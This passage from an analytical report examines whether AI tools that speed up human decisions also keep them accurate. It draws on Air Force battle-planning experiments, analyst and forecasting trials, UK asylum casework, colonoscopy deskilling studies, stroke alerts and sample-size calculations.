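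The list also includes only mistakes that anyone can prove by looking something up. If a lawyer relies on an AI summary and overlooks the client's best argument, no judge will issue an order about it.

### Sentencing, credibility and settlement

The trials cover a fairly narrow part of legal work. Students searched case files for required facts, found passages in complaints, and wrote or revised documents. Nobody had to sentence a defendant, decide whether a witness was telling the truth, or advise a client on whether to accept a settlement.

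Risk scores in criminal courts estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. The studies of these scores that Nielsen and colleagues review looked at what happened to defendants, not whether judges worked faster. The results conflict. Virginia gave judges risk scores in the hope of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges departed from the scores to be more lenient with young defendants and less lenient with Black defendants, and the overall incarceration rate didn't fall. In Travis County, Texas, fewer people were in jail awaiting trial after judges began to receive scores, and racial disparities didn't get worse.

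Accuracy is also much harder to measure in these tasks. Even in the default judgment audit, pairs of students who followed the same written guidelines disagreed in 12% of cases about whether the date of last payment was proven and recent enough. When a client accepts a settlement, nobody finds out how a trial would have turned out.

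## What do military planning exercises and studies of analysts show?

Military planners rarely find out how a plan they rejected would have turned out. In a simulated battle, experts can at least judge whether each plan would have worked. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools this way in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies and Air Force programmers spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. The battle managers try the tools and suggest changes.

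In the first experiment, in April 2025, a command staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the Air Force announced AI had made the staff's decisions seven times faster and tripled the number of valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error". Because the scenario with AI came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

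### Sixteen times faster, or 400 times

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff had taken about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted this into plans per second:

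(10 plans ÷ 8 seconds) ÷ (3 plans ÷ 960 seconds) = 400.

The headline figure of 400 therefore reflects that AI produced more plans as well as that it produced them sooner. If we compare only how long it took to get a set of plans, AI was 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, gave a much lower figure. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, he says the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" and produced thirty times as many solutions. He doesn't explain what he is comparing in the sixteen-fold figure.

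Claude also said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as a plan that relies on a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, an example he gives in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The official release sounds more positive. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance".

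Both accounts can be true, because people also propose plans that won't work. But the Air Force published neither error rate. The only accuracy figure is for one company's tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%.

Even at the same error rate as people, AI produces many more bad plans because it produces many more plans. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, about 90 of the solutions to each problem wouldn't work. If vetting each solution took 30 seconds, a person would need 50 hours to vet 6,000.

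Nobody would vet every plan, since the tools rank their recommendations and a battle manager can start at the top. The useful accuracy figures would therefore be how often the highest-ranked plans work and how often battle managers notice when they don't. The Air Force has published neither. Checking Claude's ten plans at the same 30 seconds each would add five minutes, and the AI-assisted method would still be about three times faster than the staff, who took 16 minutes. At 95 seconds each, it would save no time, and a subtle error about sensors and weather could easily take that long to find.

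### A tool that made fewer errors than people

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results of DASH-3, a September 2025 exercise in which American, Canadian and British personnel planned whole courses of action, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting navy ship. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and valid.

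Judged on producing workable plans, this tool was much faster and much more accurate than the human planners, but the comparison favours the tool in several ways. Ohlund explained most of them in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97% is the result for the best of six companies' tools, while the 48% is for people in general. The best of six human teams would also have scored above the human average. The Air Force hasn't published results for the other five tools, so we don't know how a typical one did. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that were a good foundation to build on.

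Everyone received the same briefing, about 20 pages with spreadsheets of weapon statistics, but the winning company had also reformatted all of it for its software. Neither the 19 minutes nor the one minute includes that work. The people had to remember what they had read, and many forgot or confused it under pressure, while the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

The organisers meant the exercise to be stressful and unfamiliar. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Because the real data is classified, participants worked with approximations, on a system they didn't normally use. They would probably score higher than 48% on their usual work.

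The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures by hand. This made the exercise easier for the tools than a real battle in this respect, so the 97% is weak evidence that the tools no longer make the kind of mistake Claude described.

Ohlund's caveats give reason to doubt that the gap would be as large in practice, but not to think that people would have done better than the best tool in this exercise. A gap of 49 percentage points is large, and people in war often do face unfamiliar problems under stress. A military could also prepare its data before a conflict begins, when time matters less.

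But this compares AI's plans with people's plans, whereas the Air Force wants battle managers to choose among plans that AI proposes. A bad proposal becomes an escaped error only if the battle manager accepts it. To measure that, the Air Force would have to score the plans that battle managers chose with and without AI.

Generating plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff produce a plan they can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long and AI made this one instantaneous, Amdahl's law implies that the whole process would be only 8% faster. This is just an illustration, since the steps surely differ in length, but a tool that is 95% faster at one step may shorten the whole process only a little. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

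### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. The first generated options for dealing with a target, the second matched weapons to each option, and the third planned the supporting aircraft and equipment. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier but could do five or six in that time with the tool.

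That would be an impressive gain, but it is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice. The Air Force's scientist reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week but gave no figures. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still going on and that early trends showed a significant acceleration. Neither article contains an error rate.

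Errors matter more when tools work in a chain, because each tool builds on the previous one's output. In a hypothetical chain of three tools that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, the final plan would be right only about 73% of the time. Battle managers may catch some mistakes, but checking after each tool makes the process take longer.

The Air Force held another DASH experiment in July 2026 and described it in September. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software measured the crews' runs with and without the companies' tools. Some comparative figures must therefore exist, but the Air Force published none for speed or errors. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", and that the future of battle management isn't only about reacting faster. Such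 problems are closer to real judgment tasks, but experts will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

### Is a faster decision a military advantage?

The Air Force has good reason to care about speed, because a commander and the enemy are both gathering information, making decisions and giving orders at the same time. If one side completes this cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. In that case, a decent plan made quickly may be more useful than an excellent one that takes longer.

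Suppose an enemy missile launcher will stay in place for 15 minutes. A staff that needs 19 minutes to plan will be too late, however good its plan, while a tool that needs one minute gives the commander a chance. If the launcher will be there all day, the 18 minutes saved matter very little and the quality of the plan matters much more. The time saved is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. An evaluator could instead count the plans that were both workable and ready in time.

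Even under a short deadline, a fast plan is better than no plan only if a bad plan does little harm. Sending aircraft after a launcher that has already left wastes fuel and endangers the crews. Striking a school that an analyst mistook for a barracks kills people, which no later correction can undo. A side that plans faster may also gain nothing if something else causes the delay, such as waiting for approval or for aircraft.

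Armed forces already use AI to act faster in war. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that year's American campaign against Iran. They report that this was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

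A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't prove that people failed to check them, because many people can check at once. If a careful check takes an analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets a day need 500 hours of work, or 21 analysts on duty at all times, and 5,000 targets a day need 104. A large military could find that many analysts. But these figures only count targets, so we can't tell from them how many were correctly identified or how carefully anyone looked.

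Kane and Chaudhry support using AI more widely, and think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. But they object that it must now adopt leading models within 30 days of release without enough staff or infrastructure to evaluate them. They worry about automation bias, since a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates is easy to accept. They also expect the opposite problem, that operators who don't know when a model fails may stop trusting it and work around it. Hurrying the evaluation would then slow adoption.

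Their evidence on reliability is weaker than their argument. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Recalling facts is a different task from ranking targets in supplied data, and the benchmark dates from 2025. If its results don't apply to target selection, evidence on that task is still needed.

Success with narrow tasks could also lead people to trust AI more with broader ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that if machines increasingly "get it right" in tactical planning, political and strategic staff who are short of time will give their advice more weight. The paper also found that users could make models' advice less escalatory with simple changes, so it is not an argument against using them. But 97% valid plans in a simulated air battle is weak evidence that a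 model's advice on responding to a nuclear threat is sound, just as the consultants' good results on the shoe tasks did not predict the problems with the brand case.

### Analysts who were faster, and sometimes worse

Intelligence analysts usually have longer to decide than battle managers. Pfaff (2026) writes in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced and how reliable it is. AI could help them do this or lead them to do less of it.

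Trials that measure both the speed and the quality of analysts' conclusions are hard to find. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for analysing publicly available information in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. None tested whether decisions made with AI were faster, more accurate or better calibrated. (An analyst is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The review could have missed some studies because Palmieri and colleagues selected them by hand, and there may also be secret studies.

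They also show why testing the AI alone isn't enough. In one study they review, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with 72% for human experts. In another, which followed the steps of a real analyst's job, no model wrote acceptable reports on complex attackers. Today's models may well write better reports, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure that.

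Researchers can run trials with real analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgments about whether images were real or AI-generated. The experiment tested training, but a similar design could test an AI assistant. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, has a programme to build AI that suggests evidence and points out weak reasoning in analysts' draft reports. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes plans for an independent team to test whether the reports get better. No results appear to be public yet.

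There are no results yet for intelligence analysts, so the nearest evidence comes from people with similar jobs. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested two versions of an AI assistant for people who investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) gave public-sector staff two tasks, one based on documents and one on data.

| Task | Time with AI | Accuracy or quality with AI |
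|---|---|---|
| Security alerts, one-time guidance | 24% less | 86.5% correct, up from 65.4% |
| Security alerts, iterative guidance | 2% less | 65.4% correct, no change |
| Answering questions from documents | 34% less | 17% higher |
| Analysing data | No clear difference | 12% lower |

AI made people faster and better at two of the four tasks, and slightly changed or reduced their performance at the others. In the security experiment, nobody working unaided recognised a false alarm, while just over half did with one-time guidance. But the percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 people, so a larger trial could produce different results.

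Microsoft tested its own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails in a larger trial with 167 security analysts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports that the agent made analysts faster and more accurate. The researchers told participants that about 80% of the emails the agent flags as malicious are malicious, and that about 95% of those it clears are harmless. For example, if five of 25 emails were malicious, an agent with these rates would flag four of them and one harmless email, and clear the other 20, including the fifth malicious one.

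Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts in the trial still had to review the whole queue, so they had a chance to catch the fifth email. In ordinary use, the product closes the emails it clears, which saves more time but means nobody looks at the fifth email. A company should therefore test the agent the way it plans to use it.

Evidence from financial analysts shows more clearly that faster work can be less accurate. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examines what happened after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who used it published more promptly, drew on 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%.

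Xue and colleagues think the analysts had trouble combining so much more information, especially when they were already busy. Nobody assigned the platform at random, so other differences between its users and other analysts could have contributed. But *Generative AI for Analysts* reports little difference in the number of sources during 2023 and a sharp rise in early 2024, which makes the platform a plausible cause.

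### Forecasters with an AI assistant

Forecasting is a good test of judgment because everyone eventually learns the answer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 991 people to different AI assistants and asked them to predict six quantities, such as an exchange rate or the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in a month. One assistant used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the habits of unusually good forecasters. Another used the same model but was instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The comparison group had an older model that did not provide forecasts.

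The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the older model, and the biased one reduced it by 28%. One question about bitcoin strongly affected this odd result. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. People evidently didn't just copy the biased assistant. When the researchers asked it directly about migrant arrivals, its forecast was nearly six times too high, yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the comparison group.

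That is more encouraging than the trial in which flawed advice from ChatGPT made doctors less accurate, but the comparison group also had AI, so we don't know how people would have done without it. The experiment mainly measured accuracy, and we can't tell from it whether people reached their better forecasts sooner.

A smaller study suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the assistant. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had 77 people estimate the probabilities of real events. She gave each estimate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 1 if the event happens and 81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 25.

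| Forecasters | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone | | 5.5 |

People with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 without it, but results varied widely with how they used it. Those who used AI to confirm an earlier guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question, while those who used it to challenge their reasoning beat the average AI model.

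Ming calls this a pilot, and the groups are too small and too loosely defined to support firm conclusions. She sorted people by how they had used the AI, so the best forecasters may have been good at forecasting however they used it. Participants also worked in teams of three, so nine people may represent only a few independent results. People described as mostly adopting the AI's answers should have scored close to the AI's 5.5, but they scored 10.4, so that description can't be entirely accurate.

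## Who bears the cost after the clock stops, and when is speed itself a benefit?

Unlike forecasters, who eventually learn whether they were right, a Home Office caseworker who wrongly refuses an asylum claim often doesn't find out, because the department's computer system has not been able to pass appeal results back to the units that made the decisions. The applicant has to wait for an appeal, a judge has to hear it, and the government may have to house the applicant in the meantime. A time-saved metric leaves all of this out if it stops the clock when the caseworker issues the decision.

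In December 2022 the British government promised to clear a backlog of old asylum claims by the end of 2023. The drive that followed was in effect a large test of making decisions faster. The Home Office didn't start piloting its AI tools for caseworkers until May 2024, so AI had little to do with the results.

### What happened to the quality of decisions

Initial asylum decisions more than quadrupled from 2022 to 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025). The Home Office recruited over 800 decision-makers between January and September 2023. Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the department hadn't assessed candidates for the skills the job requires, such as analysing evidence. The Home Office also limited interviews to two hours and let caseworkers grant some well-supported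 claims without one. By March 2024, 86,460 cases were waiting for a decision, 35% fewer than a year earlier, according to the Home Office's *How many people do we grant protection to?*

The Home Office wants at least 75% of the decisions it checks to be satisfactory, meaning they contain only minor errors. Between July 2019 and December 2020, it met that target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. Tuckett used the department's checks to calculate its later performance.

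| | April 2023 to March 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 998 | 3,069 | 3,040 |
| Satisfactory | 45% | 51% | 54% |
| Serious faults, but outcome probably right | 48% | 42% | 40% |
| Outcome probably wrong | 7% | 7% | 6% |

The last row also includes some decisions with serious failures in areas such as safeguarding, whatever the outcome.

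More than half of the decisions checked in the first of these years had a serious fault. But we can't attribute the whole fall from about 75% to the drive because, according to the blog post *A quick one from me on the stats*, the Home Office changed its scoring method in October 2022. The figures are also uncertain. For the latest period, the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory, while Tuckett's inspectors got 54% and couldn't reconcile the two figures.

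The Home Office also checked least when it was deciding fastest. In *An inspection of asylum casework* from 2023, an earlier Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration complained that routine checks had been "sacrificed for increased productivity". Of the cases the Home Office counted as decided since June 2022, 22% were withdrawn claims, and it had formally checked only one of those. According to a Home Office reply, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had warned that streamlining might lead to flawed decisions or the withdrawal of genuine claims.

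Speed alone doesn't explain the poor quality. The Home Office made fewer decisions in early 2024, then more again from the end of that year, yet quality in the final period was better than during the drive. The National Audit Office blames relaxed recruitment for part of the problem. Tuckett also cites short training, rigid interviews and too little learning from mistakes.

How many errors escaped depends on what counts as an error. In 2023–24, 55% of decisions had a serious fault, but only 7% probably had the wrong outcome. The Home Office has planned to call the decisions in the third row of the table "correct decisions with errors", so 93% of that year's decisions would count as correct. But a refusal with poor reasons may be easier to challenge even if the outcome is right, so those faults can still make work for other people.

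### Did faster decisions cause more appeals?

New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to over 29,000 in 2023–24. Worse decisions could have contributed, but more refusals would have led to more appeals anyway. Caseworkers granted 76% of claims in 2022, according to the Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog*, and 67% in 2023, according to IPPR's *Asylum backlog easing, but hotels still full* (2025). The share they refused therefore rose from 24% to 33%. With four times as many decisions, the number of refusals rose by a factor of about

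4 × 33 ÷ 24 = 5.5.

Appeals rose by a factor of only 3.6, so the rise is no evidence that refusals got worse. It doesn't show that they got better either, because the years don't match exactly and appeals lag behind refusals.

The grant rate kept falling and reached 47% in 2024. The Home Office attributes this to a new standard of proof, though the mix of nationalities also affects the rate. The National Audit Office suggests that poor decisions created extra work for the tribunals. Tuckett's inspection didn't examine that link, and he says establishing it would take more work.

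Judges overturn many refusals. They decided 49% of the asylum appeals that ended between July and September 2025, and applicants won 39% of those decided. *A quick one from me on the stats* therefore calls the Home Office's estimate that only 6% of decisions are probably wrong "unrealistically generous".

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 6% covers all decisions and the 39% covers only refusals that reached a judge. Suppose caseworkers refuse 52 claims in every hundred and 68% of those applicants appeal, which is roughly what happened in 2024–25. At the rates above, judges would overturn about seven of the 52 refusals, which is close to the Home Office's estimate. But one side or the other would withdraw from another 13 appeals. The post argues that the Home Office probably gave up many of these because it couldn't defend the refusal. If so, its checks miss a lot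 of wrong refusals. In 2024, a Home Office unit that reviews some appeals before the hearing found that 74% of the refusals it withdrew were incorrect or partly flawed.

A refusal that a judge overturns may have been right when the caseworker made it. The judge may have new evidence, or the applicant's country may have become more dangerous. Successful challenges are also not new. For claims made between 2007 and 2022, the grant rate after appeals and reconsiderations averaged 20 percentage points higher than the initial rate, according to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026).

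Appeals also don't reveal wrongful grants. In 2025 a Home Office team checked 47 grants and concluded that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision, though some of those recipients were no doubt refugees.

### Who pays

By the end of June 2026, much of the asylum queue had moved from the Home Office to the tribunals. Only 32,401 cases were still waiting for an initial decision, according to EIN's *Asylum claims decline*, but a record 90,341 appeals were open, according to Jones (2026) in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*.

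The government can't remove people who are waiting for an appeal, and it houses them if they are destitute. The average wait is over a year. In 2024–25 the government spent about £442 million on registering and deciding asylum claims, £102 million on appeals, and £3.4 billion on accommodation and support. A caseworker who saves an hour by rushing a refusal can therefore leave taxpayers paying for a year of someone's housing. A wrongly refused applicant may spend that year living on about £49 a week, normally without permission to work.

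The Home Office later loses some of the time it saves. When interviews had no time limit, 2.1% of them required another interview, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. If each extra interview takes two hours, that increase adds about 19 minutes to the average claim, so a time limit has to save more than that to save any time overall. The limit wasn't the only cause, since Tuckett found that poor interviewing also led to many repeat interviews, and the Home Office says it has allowed longer interviews since November 2024. Caseworkers also lose time following up errors that colleagues made when registering claims.

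The drive cost local councils money even when the decisions were right. People who received asylum had 28 days to leave their Home Office accommodation, and many more than before turned up at council offices homeless. A count of decisions per week leaves out this cost, just as it leaves out caseworkers' errors.

### Losing skill

People who get used to working with AI may become worse at working without it. A pilot study can easily miss this, because the decline may take months to develop and only shows when the tool is switched off.

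The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Sánchez reports that these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived, but in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

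The six-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed between the periods.

If the loss was real, researchers running a trial at those centres could have mistaken it for a benefit of AI. Suppose that with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients, the same rate as before AI was introduced. A researcher who compared colonoscopies with and without AI in the later period would conclude that AI raised detection by six points, when it had only made the doctors worse at finding adenomas on their own.

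In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
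|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but afterwards neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. In the Polish study the odds were 31% lower, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

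The Norwegian study isn't a replication of the Polish one, though, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a loss among the less experienced doctors. They had more than a year of extra practice by the final phase, which may have offset any loss, and some of them did very few colonoscopies in that phase.

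Pedersen and colleagues also describe a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The study lasted three years, so gains from ordinary practice could again have hidden a loss. One of the three studies found a decline, and none settles the question. We know even less about caseworkers. A caseworker who has relied on summaries for a year may get worse at spotting contradictions in a transcript, but a pilot lasting a few weeks wouldn't show it.

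### The cost of waiting

Leaving the asylum backlog alone would have been wrong. In March 2023, 133,607 cases were waiting for an initial decision. People with a right to protection were living on a small allowance, were mostly unable to work, and didn't know whether they could stay. The National Audit Office points out that long waits also make it harder for refugees to integrate once they are accepted.

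A prompt decision with a small risk of error can be better than a late one that is certain to be right. Suppose faster decisions shorten every applicant's wait by six months but cause five more wrong refusals per hundred claims, each of which takes another year to correct on appeal. Over a hundred claims, applicants save 50 years of waiting and lose five. With that error rate and appeal time, faster decisions reduce total waiting if they save each applicant more than about 18 days.

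That is a strong argument, and anyone who wants caseworkers to take longer has to answer it. Its weakness is that the gains and losses fall on different people. Ninety-five applicants get their answer sooner, while five refugees wait longer or, if they don't appeal, may be sent back to danger. About a third of those refused in 2024–25 didn't appeal. The argument is much stronger if wrong refusals are easy to correct.

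Delay can also change the decision. Caseworkers granted 98% of Syrian claims in the year to June 2025 and 10% in the following year, so a Syrian's chances depended heavily on when the Home Office decided the claim. Waiting can help other applicants, because someone who has built a life in Britain in the meantime may have a better chance on appeal.

Faster initial decisions only help if people leave the queue sooner. The National Audit Office followed up a sample of 5,000 people who had claimed asylum in January 2023. Of these, 41% still had an open claim, even though they weren't waiting for an appeal or for the Home Office to consider new evidence. One major reason is that the government can't remove some people whose claims have failed, a problem that faster decisions don't solve.

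### When a surrogate stops working

Time saved is a surrogate outcome when someone uses it as evidence that a tool helps patients or applicants. Surrogates are often necessary because the outcome that matters may take years to appear. A surrogate is reliable only if it has a known link to that outcome and the link still holds when a new tool changes the surrogate.

Colonoscopy shows how the second condition can fail. Patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to get bowel cancer later or to die of it, so adenoma detection is a well-supported surrogate. But AI may raise detection mainly by finding tiny growths, few of which would have become dangerous. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that nobody has yet confirmed that AI-assisted detection reduces deaths. The Norwegian study was one step further removed, because it counted larger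 polyps as a surrogate for adenomas, which are themselves a surrogate for cancer.

### Minutes that matter in stroke

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery and brain tissue dies until doctors restore the blood flow. They can do this with a thrombectomy, passing a device through an artery to remove the clot. Earlier trials found that patients recover better the sooner this happens, and in some of that research even 15 minutes made a measurable difference.

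In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested whether AI could save some of those minutes. The software checks brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts the whole stroke team by phone, usually within five minutes. Four Houston-area hospitals started using the alerts on different dates, in random order except that the teaching hospital went last.

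| | Before alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 140 | 103 |
| Median time from arrival to start of thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Living independently after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the researchers found that alerts saved 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2). The adjusted odds of living independently were 1.3 times as high with alerts, but this improvement could easily be due to chance, since the data fit anything from less than half the odds to four times the odds. That range is so wide that many patients were probably missing from the 90-day results.

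The fall in deaths is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to believe that saving 11 minutes cut them by more than half. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation. Fewer of the later patients had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which is associated with a higher risk of death, and that may account for some of the difference.

A trial large enough to measure the effect on recovery would be very hard to run. If treating patients 11 minutes sooner raised the share living independently from 32% to 34%, researchers would need roughly 17,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because earlier research links delay to worse recovery, a hospital can reasonably count the 11 minutes saved as a benefit without waiting for such a trial.

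Even here, time doesn't measure everything. The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so its results would leave out any patient whose clot both the software and the doctors missed. They also leave out the time doctors spent on false alarms. A hospital would have to check both separately.

It also needs a fair comparison. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 222 patients at one hospital before and after it began using the same company's software, and reports faster treatment afterwards. One of the researchers works for the company. Stroke centres are always trying to treat patients faster, partly because their certification depends on it, so treatment might have become quicker without the software.

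### When time can stand in for the outcome

The stroke alerts meet most of the conditions for using time as a surrogate. Faster asylum casework meets few of them.

| Condition | Stroke alerts | Faster asylum casework |
|---|---|---|
| The clock measures a delay that harms someone | Yes, the patient's wait for treatment | Not if it measures the caseworker's minutes |
| Earlier research shows how much harm the delay does | Yes, though mostly for carefully selected patients | Waiting clearly does harm, but the amount is hard to estimate |
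| Working faster doesn't make the decision worse | Plausible, but the trial didn't count missed clots | Doubtful, given the quality of decisions during the drive |
| The time saved isn't lost again later | Yes, as far as the start of treatment | No, if wrong refusals lead to appeals |

The Home Office could meet more of these conditions by measuring the time from a person's claim to the final outcome, including any appeal. A wrong refusal that led to an appeal would then make the department look slower instead of faster. The measure would still miss people who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal, so it couldn't replace checks on quality. The government also can't calculate it routinely at present, because the Home Office, the courts and local councils don't share a case number for following a claim from start to finish.

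## How should AI support for judgment be evaluated instead?

An agency can find out whether an AI tool makes its decisions worse even if it can't follow every claim to its final outcome. It has to measure both time and errors, and it needs far more cases to measure errors than to measure time.

Suppose an agency decides 40,000 disability benefit claims a year. Its 50 caseworkers spend 100 minutes on the average claim and get 10% of decisions wrong. A company offers the agency a tool that summarises case files.

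### A trial of the summary tool

The agency first randomly selects which claims come with a summary. Giving the tool to half the caseworkers instead would be simpler but less precise, because some caseworkers make more mistakes than others. If their error rates typically differ from the average by four percentage points, the difference between two groups of 25 has a standard error of about 1.1 points, however many claims they handle. The agency then couldn't reliably rule out an increase in the error rate of less than about three points.

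Assigning the tool by claim avoids most of this problem, because every caseworker handles claims with and without the tool. But switching between two ways of working may confuse staff and make the trial less realistic, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), which advises British government departments.

The agency times the whole job, including any screening of the summaries, which specialists did in the Home Office pilot. Every claim stays in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the caseworker ignored the summary. Otherwise, caseworkers could make the tool look faster than it is by skipping the summary on difficult claims.

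Experienced auditors then review finished decisions from both groups, with the summaries removed. They decide each claim from the full file before they read the caseworker's decision, so a well-written letter doesn't sway them. They count wrong awards, wrong refusals and badly reasoned decisions separately. In the Kenyan clinics, Korom and colleagues counted errors in history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment separately, so they could report that none of the specific failures they tracked became more common with AI.

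Missed errors shrink the measured difference, so the agency should also give its auditors some files with known errors to estimate how much they miss.

### Why a pilot sized for time can't measure errors

Suppose the tool cuts working time by 32%. Some claims take much longer than others, so researchers usually compare the logarithms of the times. In the programming experiment, Lijo found that the standard deviation on this scale was 0.60 without AI and 0.66 with it. With a spread of 0.6, the number of claims needed in each group is

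2 × (2.8 × 0.6 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.68))² ≈ 38,

or about 40 to be safe. The 2.8 again stands for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Now suppose the agency wants to rule out a rise of two percentage points in its 10% error rate. If the tool really makes no difference to errors, each group needs

2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 3,500

claims, about 90 times as many. A pilot with 40 claims in each group would find about four wrong decisions in each. The 95% interval for the difference would extend about 13 points either way, so the error rate could have more than doubled without the agency knowing.

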